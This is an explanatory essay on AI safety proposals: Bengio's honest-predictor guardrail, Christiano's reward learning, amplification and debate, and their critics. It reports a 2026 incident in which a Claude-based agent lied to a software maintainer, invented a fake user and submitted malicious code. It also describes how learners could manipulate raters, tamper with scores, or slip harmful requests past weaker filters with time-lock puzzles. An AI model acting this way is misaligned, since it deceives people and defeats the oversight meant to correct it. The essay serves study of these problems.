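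R should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 users would take 100 wrongly approved replies to each. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. If the errors are correlated, the fraction could be far larger. A predictor that generally underestimates slow psychological harm might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If one predictor in a million does this, R is at least one in a million.

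In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio says that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network couldn't do except by incredible luck, and that such a network can't do much evil. But random networks are harmless largely because they are incompetent. The theorem requires dangerous predictors to be rare among the random networks that happen to predict as well as a trained one. Hardly any random network does, so no one can measure R by drawing networks at random. The paper proposes that researchers instead search for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss. This search could refute the claim that R is small if it found many, but it could not establish the claim by finding none.

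The argument that C is small relies on consequence invariance. If no training signal rewards harm, training can favour dangerous predictors only by accident. The probability of that accident is hard to estimate, because training selects for whatever helps a network predict. If a general habit of pursuing goals helped, training would favour it without measuring any consequences.

The argument also requires a neutral prior and a dataset that nobody has designed to cause harm. A guardrail that used the exact posterior would also have to be safe enough over the whole period of use. Under that last condition, a simpler result holds that doesn't involve C. If training brings the predictor ever closer to the posterior, the safety of the guarded system approaches that of a system whose guardrail uses the exact posterior. This result doesn't cover what happens before the predictor gets close.

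Bengio and colleagues exclude several dangers from the theorem:

- honest mistakes due to too little data or computation, including hazards that the data give no reason to expect
- people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor
- hostile queries and poisoned data
- several predictors interacting with one another
- agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

### Predictors that plan

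To forecast a grandmaster's next move, a predictor has to work out which moves are good. That alone doesn't give it a goal, just as a historian can reconstruct Napoleon's plans without wanting to carry them out. The predictor's posterior can likewise include hypotheses about malicious agents without the predictor sharing their goals. If the evidence supported such a hypothesis, an honest predictor would also give a high probability to the harm those agents would do, and the guardrail would become stricter.

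A predictor that plans its own reasoning is a harder case. Its computing time is limited, so it will do better if it chooses which calculations to make, and choosing steps to reach a result is a kind of planning. Its aim might be only to answer the current question correctly. But training could also produce a network with a broader aim, such as being right as often as possible in future, which answers accurately for now because accuracy serves that aim. Both networks would fit the past data equally well.

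Bengio and colleagues have several answers to this. At the exact posterior, the prior and the data fix every response, so a hidden aim could not affect them. A network that only approximates the posterior would have to underestimate danger on many related questions to work towards a catastrophe, and training includes such questions and penalizes the errors. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio adds that the predictor would have no memory, which makes it harder to carry out a plan across questions. The Explainer would also have to state the reasoning in words that people can inspect.

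The penalty is weakest for rare questions. A network could be accurate on everything except questions about one kind of event that seldom or never comes up in training, and those errors would add almost nothing to its loss. This is similar to Cohen and colleagues' hypothesis about Hugh, who behaves normally until something unprecedented happens. Consequence invariance removes the best-understood source of goals, which is an advantage over training by reward, but it doesn't prove that a capable predictor will have no goals.

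### The predictor as a guardrail

Companies already use AI systems to monitor their agents, usually either a small classifier or a full-sized language model. Bengio argues that the classifier may be too weak to keep up with the agent, and that the language model may itself be dishonest. An honest predictor would avoid the second problem.

Before the agent acts, a program uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the action goes ahead and if it doesn't. The program blocks the action if the increase exceeds a threshold. The 2026 paper measures the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) where p is the probability of harm, so the threshold limits the factor by which the odds of harm may grow.

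Suppose an agent wants to install an update on a hospital's computers. The predictor puts the probability of a serious failure at 0.1% without the update and 0.4% with it, so the odds rise about fourfold, from 1:999 to 4:996. If the guardrail's threshold is a tenfold rise, it allows the update.

But the predictor's estimates are uncertain. If each of the two odds could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true rise could be as much as 16-fold. To ensure the true rise stays below tenfold, the program has to block any action with an estimated rise of 2.5-fold or more, so it blocks this one. With a more accurate predictor, the program would need a smaller margin and could allow more actions.

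People have to choose the threshold, which Bengio regards as a decision for society. A limit on the relative rise in risk can be lax when the risk is already high. An action that raises the probability of harm from 20% to 40% multiplies the odds by less than three, so a tenfold threshold would allow it.

Small risks also accumulate. If each of a hundred actions raises the odds of harm by 5% and the effects multiply, the odds rise about 130-fold. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget for all its actions, but leave the details to later work.

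They also assume that doing nothing is safe. This is reasonable when somebody asks for dangerous information. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, then a 30% chance that revealing this answer would lead to harm, and the program withholds it. Doing nothing is less safe when a driverless car has to brake or swerve, so a guardrail there needs a cautious action to fall back on. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI guardrail as one part of a larger system that also has independent verification and operational controls.

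### Filters and the systems they check

A guardrail is a filter, and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, an attacker can get harmful requests past any filter much weaker than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to seal but take a long computation to open. The attacker seals a harmful request in a puzzle disguised as an ordinary prompt, which the model has time to open but a much faster filter does not.

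Roughly, the theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A related theorem covers outputs. For any model, there are a second model and a standard of harm such that even a filter that runs for longer than the model cannot tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs.

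Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main theorem is contrived, and the output theorem uses a standard of harm constructed to suit its model. The theorems show that such systems are possible, but not that ordinary training would produce them. They also show that no one can prove a filter reliable for every model by looking only at inputs and outputs.

Ball and colleagues explicitly apply this to Scientist AI. They argue that a guardrail weaker than the agent can't reliably block everything harmful, while the owner of an equally capable guardrail could use it instead of the untrusted agent.

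Bengio has two replies to the first half. One is to have the system estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and have the guardrail block an action whenever that estimate is low. This should help in unfamiliar situations, where a predictor has some chance of detecting that its answers are unreliable. It doesn't help with the prompts in the theorem, because the filter can't distinguish them from harmless ones and would have to refuse both or neither.

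The other reply is to train the agent and the guardrail together. A separately trained agent might learn where the guardrail makes mistakes, and Bengio calls the completely adversarial case hopeless. Developers who train both can keep the agent away from cases where the guardrail is unreliable. This is a good reply for LawZero's own future agent. But the guardrail would first be used to check agents that other companies have trained by reinforcement learning, and for those agents the objection largely stands. The guardrail could be much better than existing monitors and still be unreliable against an agent that is trying to get past it.

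The second half of the dilemma is less convincing. Judging a plan can be easier than inventing one, just as checking a proof is usually easier than finding it. Bengio expects a guardrail to need less computing power than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm. A company might also have a capable agent and a predictor that nobody has yet turned into an agent. But if the predictor has to be as large as the agent, training both costs roughly twice as much as training one. Bengio also intends the honest predictor to replace the untrusted agent in the long run.

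### The predictor as an agent

The basic method is to ask the predictor how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal without violating a safety goal, then take the best one. Christiano's agent asks what the user would approve of after long reflection, whereas Bengio's asks directly about results.

A very small change can turn a predictor into an agent. For example, a classifier can learn from old chess games to estimate how likely White is to win after each possible move. If somebody writes a program that plays whichever move the classifier rates highest, the result is a chess player, although the network itself has not changed. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that a program around a predictive model can easily give it goals. Whether a system has goals therefore depends on how people use the network as well as on how they trained it.

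An honest answer might also lead indirectly to an agent, as Armstrong argued about tools. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* gives the example of a plan for curing cancer, which might involve building an agent to do it. The guardrail would have to detect that danger.

Bengio sees an advantage in putting the goal in a program people can read instead of in the network's weights. That would make the agent much easier to inspect than one trained by reward. But the program has to request the right probabilities from the predictor. Suppose an honest insurance claim has a 60% chance of success and harms nobody, while a fraudulent one has an 85% chance of success and, independently, a 5% chance of serious harm. A program that maximized the chance of success without harm would choose the fraudulent claim, at 81% against 60%. The program therefore needs a separate limit on harm that rules out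 the fraudulent claim before it compares the chances of success.

An agent that searches for good actions can also find the guardrail's errors. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, and the agent considers 100,000 harmful actions, the guardrail will approve about ten. If harmful shortcuts achieve the goal best, the agent will probably pick one of those ten. The predictor's safety bound doesn't rule this out, because it concerns how rarely training produces a dangerous pattern of errors, and an agent can search for whatever errors there are.

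Joint training is meant to prevent this. A single network would evaluate actions for the agent and estimate harm for the guardrail, and training would stop the agent from optimising too hard where the guardrail was uncertain. The agent could then no longer be much more capable than its guardrail, but the two would share the same errors. A network that wrongly predicts how people will react to an action might rate the action as both effective and harmless with high confidence, so the uncertainty estimate would miss the error.

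Bengio says the guarantee doesn't formally depend on the uncertainty estimate. He expects the mathematics for the predictor to carry over to the agent, which would then have only an exponentially small chance of achieving a difficult and harmful goal. He has not published this argument. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* described agents as a current research direction, and no paper on them appears to have followed by early December.

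Such a paper will have to deal with the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem. They say the predictor doesn't need such a definition, because the definition of harm affects only the guardrail and their analysis. An agent that searches for the best action, however, puts optimization pressure on the definition.

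Bengio answers that people can describe the harm in ordinary language and the predictor can allow for different interpretations. Suppose the predictor assigns a one in three probability to "harm" including bankrupting a competitor. An action certain to bankrupt one then has at least a one in three probability of harm, and the guardrail blocks it. This works for ambiguities that the predictor recognises. It could also block many useful actions, since people disagree about what counts as harm in much of business and politics.

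### Cost and evidence

Bengio expects a Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size, because only the objective and the form of the data differ. It might be more capable, since it would have to reason in steps that it can check and learn causes that stay the same when circumstances change. It could learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next, and an agent built on it could choose experiments by how much they should reduce its uncertainty. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that the approach would be more capable, because if it were, AI companies would have more reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to their present methods.

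The 2026 paper reports no experiments. LawZero plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune larger existing models, which is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars. By May 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating government funding.

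Any loss of capability has already proved hard to measure. In LawZero's early tests, most open-weight models scored lower on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those benchmarks. A lower score for a fine-tuned Scientist AI would therefore not show that honesty had made it less capable.

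## From a reinforcement learner to a useful agent

Bengio wants to keep reward out of training, because a system that seeks reward may get it in ways nobody intended. Christiano has also worked on the opposite case, in which people have only a good reinforcement learner and must build a safe and useful agent from it.

### What the learner promises

An episodic reinforcement learner is competitive with a policy, such as Hugh's, if its regret stays small. Regret is the learner's total shortfall in reward relative to the policy. Regret also measures how long the learner needs to train. If Hugh would earn 1 in every episode, and the learner earns 0 until it has mastered the task, a regret of 500 means the learner catches up after 500 episodes.

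*Problem*, the post where Christiano defines all this, also gives a stronger version, in which the learner must do about as well as any simple modification of itself that a person could describe and implement, such as "do the same, but check every sum twice". Its regret may be higher relative to more complicated modifications.

Regret compares the learner with the policy on the same sequence of episodes, so the learner gets no credit for giving up reward in one episode to make a later one easier. A learner that did this often would earn much less reward than a modified version of itself that took the immediate reward. Christiano admits that treating each episode separately looks optimistic, but most existing algorithms already do this or need only trivial changes to do so. Developers can often enforce this separation crudely by resetting the learner between episodes.

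Reinforcement learning here includes any search for a policy that scores well, even when developers would not call it that. One example is adjusting a network until it uses an external memory well.

### An assumption that is almost free

Christiano considers this case particularly important because people who can build any kind of powerful AI can probably also build a good reinforcement learner. An algorithm that performs well in the real world, across many environments, should also perform well at episodic reinforcement learning, so having a good reinforcement learner is "almost a non-assumption".

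Reductions can be chained. If a safe agent reduces to a reinforcement learner, and a reinforcement learner reduces to a predictor, then a safe agent reduces to a predictor. Christiano accordingly writes in *The state of the steering problem* that a solution for reinforcement learners would imply a solution under essentially any other reasonable assumptions.

Predictors and question-answerers are easy to convert into reinforcement learners, because the kind of short program that makes them act can also make them choose the action with the highest expected reward. An agent with its own aims is harder to convert, because it may pursue reward only while doing so serves those aims. Christiano mentions a learner that decides at a key moment that it cares more about self-actualization. Similarly, natural selection favored humans who reproduced, yet people often choose to do other things instead.

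Even an easy conversion may not provide the full guarantee, which covers every sequence of episodes. If a predictor is accurate only in familiar situations, the learner built from it will perform well only in those situations, and its regret elsewhere could be large.

The claim that a solution would carry over to other capabilities also has weaknesses. The overheads of successive conversions multiply. If turning a predictor into a reinforcement learner adds 50% to the resources needed, and turning the learner into a safe agent adds 20%, the result needs 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 times the resources of the predictor. The conversion may also remove what made the original component attractive. People can check a predictor's forecasts against the data, but once the predictor is inside a reinforcement learner, they see only actions and rewards.

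By 2017 Christiano had narrowed the claim. The scheme he proposed that year applied only to components that developers train end to end with model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour directly without planning through a model of the world. He expected every other technique to need its own aligned version, and he named systems that plan extensively as a likely difficulty. A solution for reinforcement learners would therefore be a valuable fallback for developers relying on other AI capabilities, but using it might make their systems uncompetitive.

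In 2015 Christiano's confidence in his constructions was lowest where he assumed least:

| Starting capability | Christiano's verdict | What troubled him |
|---|---|---|
| a question-answerer that matches a human on any precise question | a reasonable candidate solution | hard to test, and hard to adapt to realistic capabilities |
| a very powerful predictor | promising but unsatisfying | the predictor has to be very powerful |
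| a reinforcement learner or supervised learner | superficially plausible | little idea whether it would really work |

This order makes sense because a question-answerer that matches a human even on questions nobody can check is already partly honest by definition, whereas a reinforcement learner is guaranteed only to get a high score. Christiano nevertheless found the whole problem much easier than he had expected. He no longer found success hard to imagine, though he could easily see how things might go wrong.

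### Scoring with help

In *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, Christiano has Hugh supply the reward. The learner answers questions, and Hugh scores each answer from −1 to 1. Over time, the learner comes to give answers that he scores highly. A program turns the learner into an agent by asking it "What should the AI do?" and carrying out the answer.

If Hugh scored alone, the learner could only become good at things he can judge. He may therefore ask the learner further questions before scoring an answer, much as a person consults J in Christiano's definition of considered judgment. Each question has a level, and Hugh can only ask questions one level below the one he is scoring. At level 0 he scores without help.

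Hugh scores only a small share of the answers. After he scores one, the program randomly picks one of the questions he asked while scoring it and has him score the learner's answer to that question, and so on down to level 0. Suppose Hugh asks five questions each time and starts at level 4. Scoring every answer would take 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 judgments, but following one random branch takes only 5, and every level still gets some training data.

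Much then depends on how Hugh scores plans. He can score some of them after seeing the results. If the learner designs a building, for example, Hugh can wait to see whether it stands up. Waiting is risky, though, because a plan could earn a high score by replacing Hugh with someone easier to please. Christiano suggests that one AI should devise the plan while another helps Hugh check that it won't interfere with his judgment. Once Hugh knows a plan is safe, he can take as long as he likes to find out whether it works.

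Hugh can also make manipulation a bad bet. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.9, successful manipulation earns 1, and manipulation that Hugh detects earns −1. If he detects it with probability p, manipulation pays only when

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) > 0.9,

which means that p is below 5%. If honest answers earned only 0.5, manipulation would pay whenever p was below 25%. It is therefore important that honest answers earn nearly full marks. To make sure that they do, Hugh can ask the learner for a better plan and give the original a high score if it is at least nearly as good as the alternative.

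Some judgments can't be explained to the person who has to score them. Christiano imagines a machine that has to convince a society of blind people that a picture shows a horse. The machine can show them that it labelled earlier pictures correctly and that the new picture is similar to those. They would be checking how the machine reached its answer rather than the answer itself, and a second AI could look for flaws in its argument. Christiano also suggests having two AIs argue in front of Hugh, an early version of debate.

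### What could go wrong

In *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, Christiano lists the proposal's weaknesses. None of them seemed fatal to him, but he wouldn't have relied on the proposal. Showing that a system is safe would still require a separate argument.

The most obvious problem is that the learner looks for the answer with the highest score, which may not be the best answer. It could exploit Hugh's biases, threaten to retaliate for a low score, or break into the computer that records the scores. Christiano's main defence is to have other AIs look for weaknesses in advance and inspect each answer before Hugh reads it. These assistants could manipulate Hugh too, so they have to be safer than the AI they check, for example by being less intelligent or by being allowed to send only short messages. Still safer AIs check the assistants, and so on, until the chain reaches an AI that people can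 judge directly.

Hugh would also give the learner harmless opportunities to cheat. In a staged argument, one side would get more time and information but have to defend an obviously false claim. If that side won, Hugh would have found a flaw in his judgment. A good episodic learner would take the reward, because refusing it in the hope of a bigger opportunity later would add to its regret. But a learner that cared about something other than reward might refuse, and Hugh would learn nothing about it.

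Another worry is that an AI's abilities may be uneven. It might learn how to gain influence long before it can predict what people approve of, or it might act well but be unable to justify its actions. Christiano thought it unlikely that an AI would understand people so poorly, and language models have since supported his view, because they learn from human writing from the start. He considered it an empirical question whether an AI could justify its actions.

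Human values could also be a handicap if gaining power is simpler than doing what people want. Christiano answers that an AI could gather resources, avoid anything really objectionable, keep its user safe, and ask the user later what to do with the resources. This strategy is hardly more complicated than gathering resources alone, so a capable learner should score at least as well as the strategy would. That seems right about the learner's ability, but the argument also depends on Hugh's scoring, because he has to notice when the learner has done something objectionable. If the best way to gain power involves terrible acts, Christiano thinks people will have to agree not to commit them, with or without AI.

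Finally, good plans may be inscrutable. An AI might think in concepts that no person shares, and its reasons for a plan might amount to "This plan will be awesome." In the worst case, people can't understand the best plan, the process that produced it or the reasons it is safe, and no AI that is easier to understand can help them. They could only wait and see what happened. In that case, Christiano worried about plans that put someone else in charge of the scores. A plan that killed everyone would leave nobody to score it highly, so the learner would have no reason to choose it. He thought the worst case was unlikely but had no compelling argument against it.

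### Is it easier to point out an exploit than to use it?

The chain of ever safer assistants depends on what Christiano calls the key assumption, that notifying people of an exploit is easier than carrying it out. Notifying them might be easier because it takes less time or intelligence, fits into a shorter message, or holds up under more cautious judgment. The assistant doesn't have to work out the whole attack, just as someone who notices that a bank's back door is unlocked can report it without knowing how to open the safe.

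Christiano was optimistic mainly because every error he had come across was easier to point out than to exploit, in at least one of these ways. But we only know about errors that somebody managed to point out, so his experience would be much the same if there were also errors that nobody had.

Deliberately planted flaws are a harder case. A programmer who hides a second password in a million lines of code can use it in seconds, while a reviewer may need months to find it. The report would be very short ("line 48,211 accepts a second password"), so the assumption holds for its length but not for the time and intelligence needed to find the flaw. Those matter more here because the plan was to use assistants that are safer partly because they are less capable. Ball and colleagues' time-lock puzzles cause the same problem for assistants that have less time to think, since a fast filter can't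 open a message that the slower model can.

Christiano has two partial answers. Hugh checks answers only rarely, so he can spend far more effort on each check than the learner spent on the answer. He may also let the assistant inspect the learner's internal reasoning, where a planted flaw should be easier to find than in the finished code. The second answer depends on being able to read that reasoning, a problem close to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

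### A cycle of overseers

In 2017 Christiano proposed a more systematic way to give Hugh help. It has three ingredients:

- *Reward learning* turns the judgments of a slow, aligned overseer into a reward for training a faster agent.
- *Robustness* keeps the agent aligned in situations that training did not cover, even if it performs badly there.
- *Amplification* makes a stronger overseer by letting a person consult many copies of the agent.

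Reward learning and robustness together produce an agent that is aligned and fast but less capable than its overseer. Amplification more than makes up for this loss of capability. Hugh might spend an hour on each judgment and consult the agent thousands of times during that hour. This takes a lot of time and computation, but Hugh and the agent should make better decisions together than the agent can alone, so they can oversee the training of a better agent. Hugh then consults copies of the better agent, and the cycle repeats.

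*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, writes the cycle in one line. If H is the human and Aₙ the agent after n rounds, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)),

where distilling means training a fast agent to do what the slow group does. It resembles HCH, in which people consult copies of themselves, but here each new agent is the product of actual training.

Christiano compares the cycle to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its network suggests promising moves, a search improves on them by looking many moves ahead, and the network then learns from the improved moves. Better suggestions make the next search stronger. In Christiano's scheme, the network corresponds to the agent and the search to Hugh's hour of consultation.

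*Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes the aim as building AI assistants that can compete with unaligned alternatives and only try to help their operators. For the cycle to achieve this, every agent in it has to be aligned, and the last one has to be as capable as its competitors.

The argument that the agents are aligned is by induction. The first overseer is an aligned human. If an overseer is aligned, and reward learning and robustness work, the agent it trains is aligned. If that agent is aligned, and amplification works, the next overseer is aligned. Every agent in the series is therefore aligned.

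According to the argument for capability, the agents can't stop improving before they reach the best that the learning algorithm can do. If they levelled off below that, amplification would produce a more capable overseer, and the algorithm could still learn from it, so the next agent would be better. This requires that amplification can improve an agent at any level short of the maximum. Christiano had not formalised either argument and wasn't sure that anyone could do so completely. He thought there was a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that the basic strategy could eventually produce aligned agents as good as any that model-free reinforcement learning can build.

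### Errors and costs

Small errors can ruin this induction, whereas a mathematical induction can run forever. Suppose each agent fails with probability 1%, Hugh consults ten of them, and a single failure spoils his decision. His decision then fails about 10% of the time. If training passes the failures on to the next agent, the failure rate rises to 63% after two rounds and almost 100% after three. Starting with an agent that fails once in a million times delays this by only four rounds.

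Christiano's remedy is a vote. Three agents each propose an action, discuss the proposals and vote on them. If sound agents always recognise each other's good proposals, the group fails only when at least two of the three fail, which has a probability of about 3ε² when each fails with probability ε. The table shows what happens in one round, with ten consultations after the vote:

| Agent's failure rate | After the vote | After the next amplification |
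|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 7% |

In this example, the error rate falls from round to round if it starts below about 3.5% and rises if it starts above that. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that agents fail independently, although all three come from the same training, and that a bad agent isn't clever enough to fool two good ones. Agents that spend time arguing also have less time for the task.

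Occasional errors do less damage in scores than in a chain of decisions. If an overseer wrongly praises a terrible action 1% of the time, the action's average score hardly changes, and the agent should still learn to avoid it. But an agent that looks for the overseer's mistakes could find cases where the overseer reliably praises a terrible action.

Christiano also estimates the cost. Suppose that reward learning and robustness make training 10% longer. The overseer gives one score for every 10,000 runs of the agent, or 0.01% of them, and each score costs as much as 1,000 runs. The extra cost is

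10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%,

which Christiano says he would be happy with. The result is very sensitive to how often the agent needs a score. At one score per hundred runs, the extra cost would be 10% + 1% × 1,000 = 1,010%, and the aligned agent would cost about eleven times as much as its competitor.

Training a series of agents takes longer still, though not necessarily much longer. If each takes a fifth as long to train as the next, the earlier ones together add 25% to the time for the last. Developers could instead use a single agent that helps Hugh score its own performance while it is still learning. This would be closer to normal practice, but the agent might manipulate the scores so that they reward further manipulation. To prevent that, Hugh would sometimes have to work without the agent's help or consult an older version of it.

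### Yudkowsky's objections

The most thorough criticism comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). In his replies, printed alongside the objections, Christiano largely accepts that the problems are real but thinks they are much easier to solve than Yudkowsky does.

One objection is that a system made of aligned parts may not itself be aligned. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers messages in Chinese by following written rules. Because he doesn't understand the messages, he couldn't choose food he likes even if his answers included an order for a meal. Similarly, thousands of kind people who each worked for one day on a small part of a problem might not know whether they were designing a medicine or a weapon.

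Yudkowsky asks how agents who can get from arithmetic to algebra in a day could together invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks. He suspects they could do it only by operating a program they don't understand, in which case their good intentions would have no effect on the program.

Christiano replies that he isn't relying on the principle that a system of aligned parts is aligned. He argues that particular kinds of optimization inside a system cause misalignment. He plans to start with weak agents that don't perform such optimization, combine them without introducing it, and repeat. He thinks experiments on simple tasks should settle whether hard thinking can be split into small pieces. His reply answers the objection as stated, but it changes the premise of the induction. An overseer now has to be free of harmful optimization as well as consist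 of aligned parts, and someone has to be able to tell whether it is free of such optimization.

Yudkowsky calls another problem "X-and-only-X". Suppose an AI writes a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can test whether the program works, but it might also manipulate the computer's memory to make the computer send out mobile phone signals. No simple test shows that a program does what it should and nothing else. Developers who don't care what else the program does can train with the simple test alone, so the careful ones fall behind. Yudkowsky thought difficulties of this kind would very plausibly add two years of work.

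To address this, Christiano wants a smarter overseer that can see the weaker agent's reasoning, which he calls informed oversight, and separate methods for finding the rare situations in which an agent would do great harm. He told Yudkowsky that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. Informed oversight requires much the same thing as ELK, which Christiano and his colleagues took up three years later. His construction from a reinforcement learner therefore depends on solving a problem that is still open.

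Yudkowsky was most interested in a version of the scheme that avoids reward and trains agents to copy people exactly. An exact copy of a good person would be just as good as that person. But exact imitation takes more ability than the original has, as Christiano had pointed out in 2014. So a system able to copy people exactly would be very powerful, and its developers would have to trust it before they had a way to make it trustworthy. Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He wanted agents whose mistakes make them less competent without making them misaligned.

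They also discussed how much slowdown would be acceptable. Yudkowsky recalled Christiano's earlier idea of training a million predictors and discarding the ones that made unfaithful predictions, which would have made the system about a million times slower. He thought a twentyfold slowdown might be tolerable. Christiano, who had by then become pessimistic about the idea, thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost certainly fatal.

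Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme can't produce a powerful aligned AI unless its users already have an aligned superintelligence. Christiano answers that the gap between overseer and pupil is always small. Before anyone tries to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199 and have it help. Yudkowsky doubts that this is enough. In a related exchange, he wrote that a human with an IQ of 100 would not build an aligned human with an IQ of 140, even in a thousand years.

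A small gap makes it harder for a pupil to deceive its overseer, which is an advantage over having people supervise a superintelligence directly. But it doesn't help with a flaw in the first agent that the overseers miss, because the cycle would pass the flaw on. Wei Dai, whose criticism won $5,000 in *Prize for probable problems*, questioned whether agents could learn to be corrigible, or willing to accept correction, in small pieces.

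### What training on scores has produced

Developers have used the simplest part of this plan, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for years. Other AIs can also help the people who rate the model's answers.

Many of the resulting models are helpful. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he writes that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, and a median human would each want after ideal reflection, he would probably choose the model, though he thinks it is a close call. This is one expert's impression of models that his own company makes, and he remains very worried about future models.

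In a July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute set a challenge for an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project. In a lecture reported by Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano said the agent treated the people in its way as an obstacle. It lied to the project's maintainer and invented another user to vouch for the code. The agent had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. The institute says no harm resulted.

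The institute then replayed the scenario, as it describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the testers asked the model separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much they improved.

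The model often recognised the harm when asked, which is mildly encouraging for Christiano's construction, in which one copy checks another. But knowing what people would object to did not stop the model from acting, so an agent can learn to predict Hugh's judgment without being guided by it.

Field presents the incident as an example of models learning to game the grading process. That is plausible, since an agent that has learned to complete tasks for a high score may treat people as obstacles. But the incident alone does not show whether the behaviour came from training on scores, from imitating human text, or from how the testers set the challenge.

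*Avoiding AI Deception* provides the most direct evidence on AI-assisted scores. It finds that penalizing the lies a detector flags works only if, among other conditions, the detector catches a large share of them. In the earlier calculation, a 5% chance of detection was enough to deter manipulation, but only because honest answers earned nearly full marks. If raters prefer pleasing lies to unwelcome truths, the detector has to catch lies much more often.

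At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He and the lectures' host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called RLHF a temporary band-aid because it rewards a model for scoring well without teaching it to want to help. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano described a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in control and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one who tried to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip".

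According to the summary of his podcast interview in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks that fixing the flaws that let models cheat and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. In 2017 he gave his own strategy a similar chance, 50%, but he was then estimating whether it could work eventually. He now sees perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year.

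Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano also thinks AI companies should stop improving pretraining and reinforcement learning for now. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. He argues that someone could steal the improved methods, and that whoever had them would then overtake a company that later slowed down because its models were misbehaving. He expects fixing this security problem would take months, possibly as long as a year.

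## From reinforcement learners to a trustworthy question-answerer through debate

One of Christiano's several ideas for helping Hugh score answers was to have two AIs argue in front of him. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) made this a training method in its own right. The method starts from a reinforcement learner, as before, but produces a question-answerer that people can trust on questions they can't check themselves. Anyone who had one could then use Christiano's loop to build an agent.

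In debate, two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the one that gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train both AIs by having them play each other, the way the program AlphaZero learned Go. After training, developers can skip the debate and take the answer.

Training rewards the debaters only for winning, so the method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. A full case for either place would cover the beaches, the prices and the weather, but each debater raises only the point most likely to change the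 judge's mind. If both choose these points well, the judge can learn which answer is better from one line of argument.

### A dispute that halves every round

Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a question far too big to work through. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and the judge checks that the parts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one part must be wrong too, so Bob points to it and Alice has to split that part in turn.

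| Range in dispute | Alice's count for each half | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge now only has to check whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the first trillion numbers takes about 40 rounds, and the judge only has to do some addition and test one number. If Alice had given the right total, she could have given the right count for every part, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

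The same method works for a long simulation. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains an error, and they continue until they disagree about a single step.

### What a limited judge can decide

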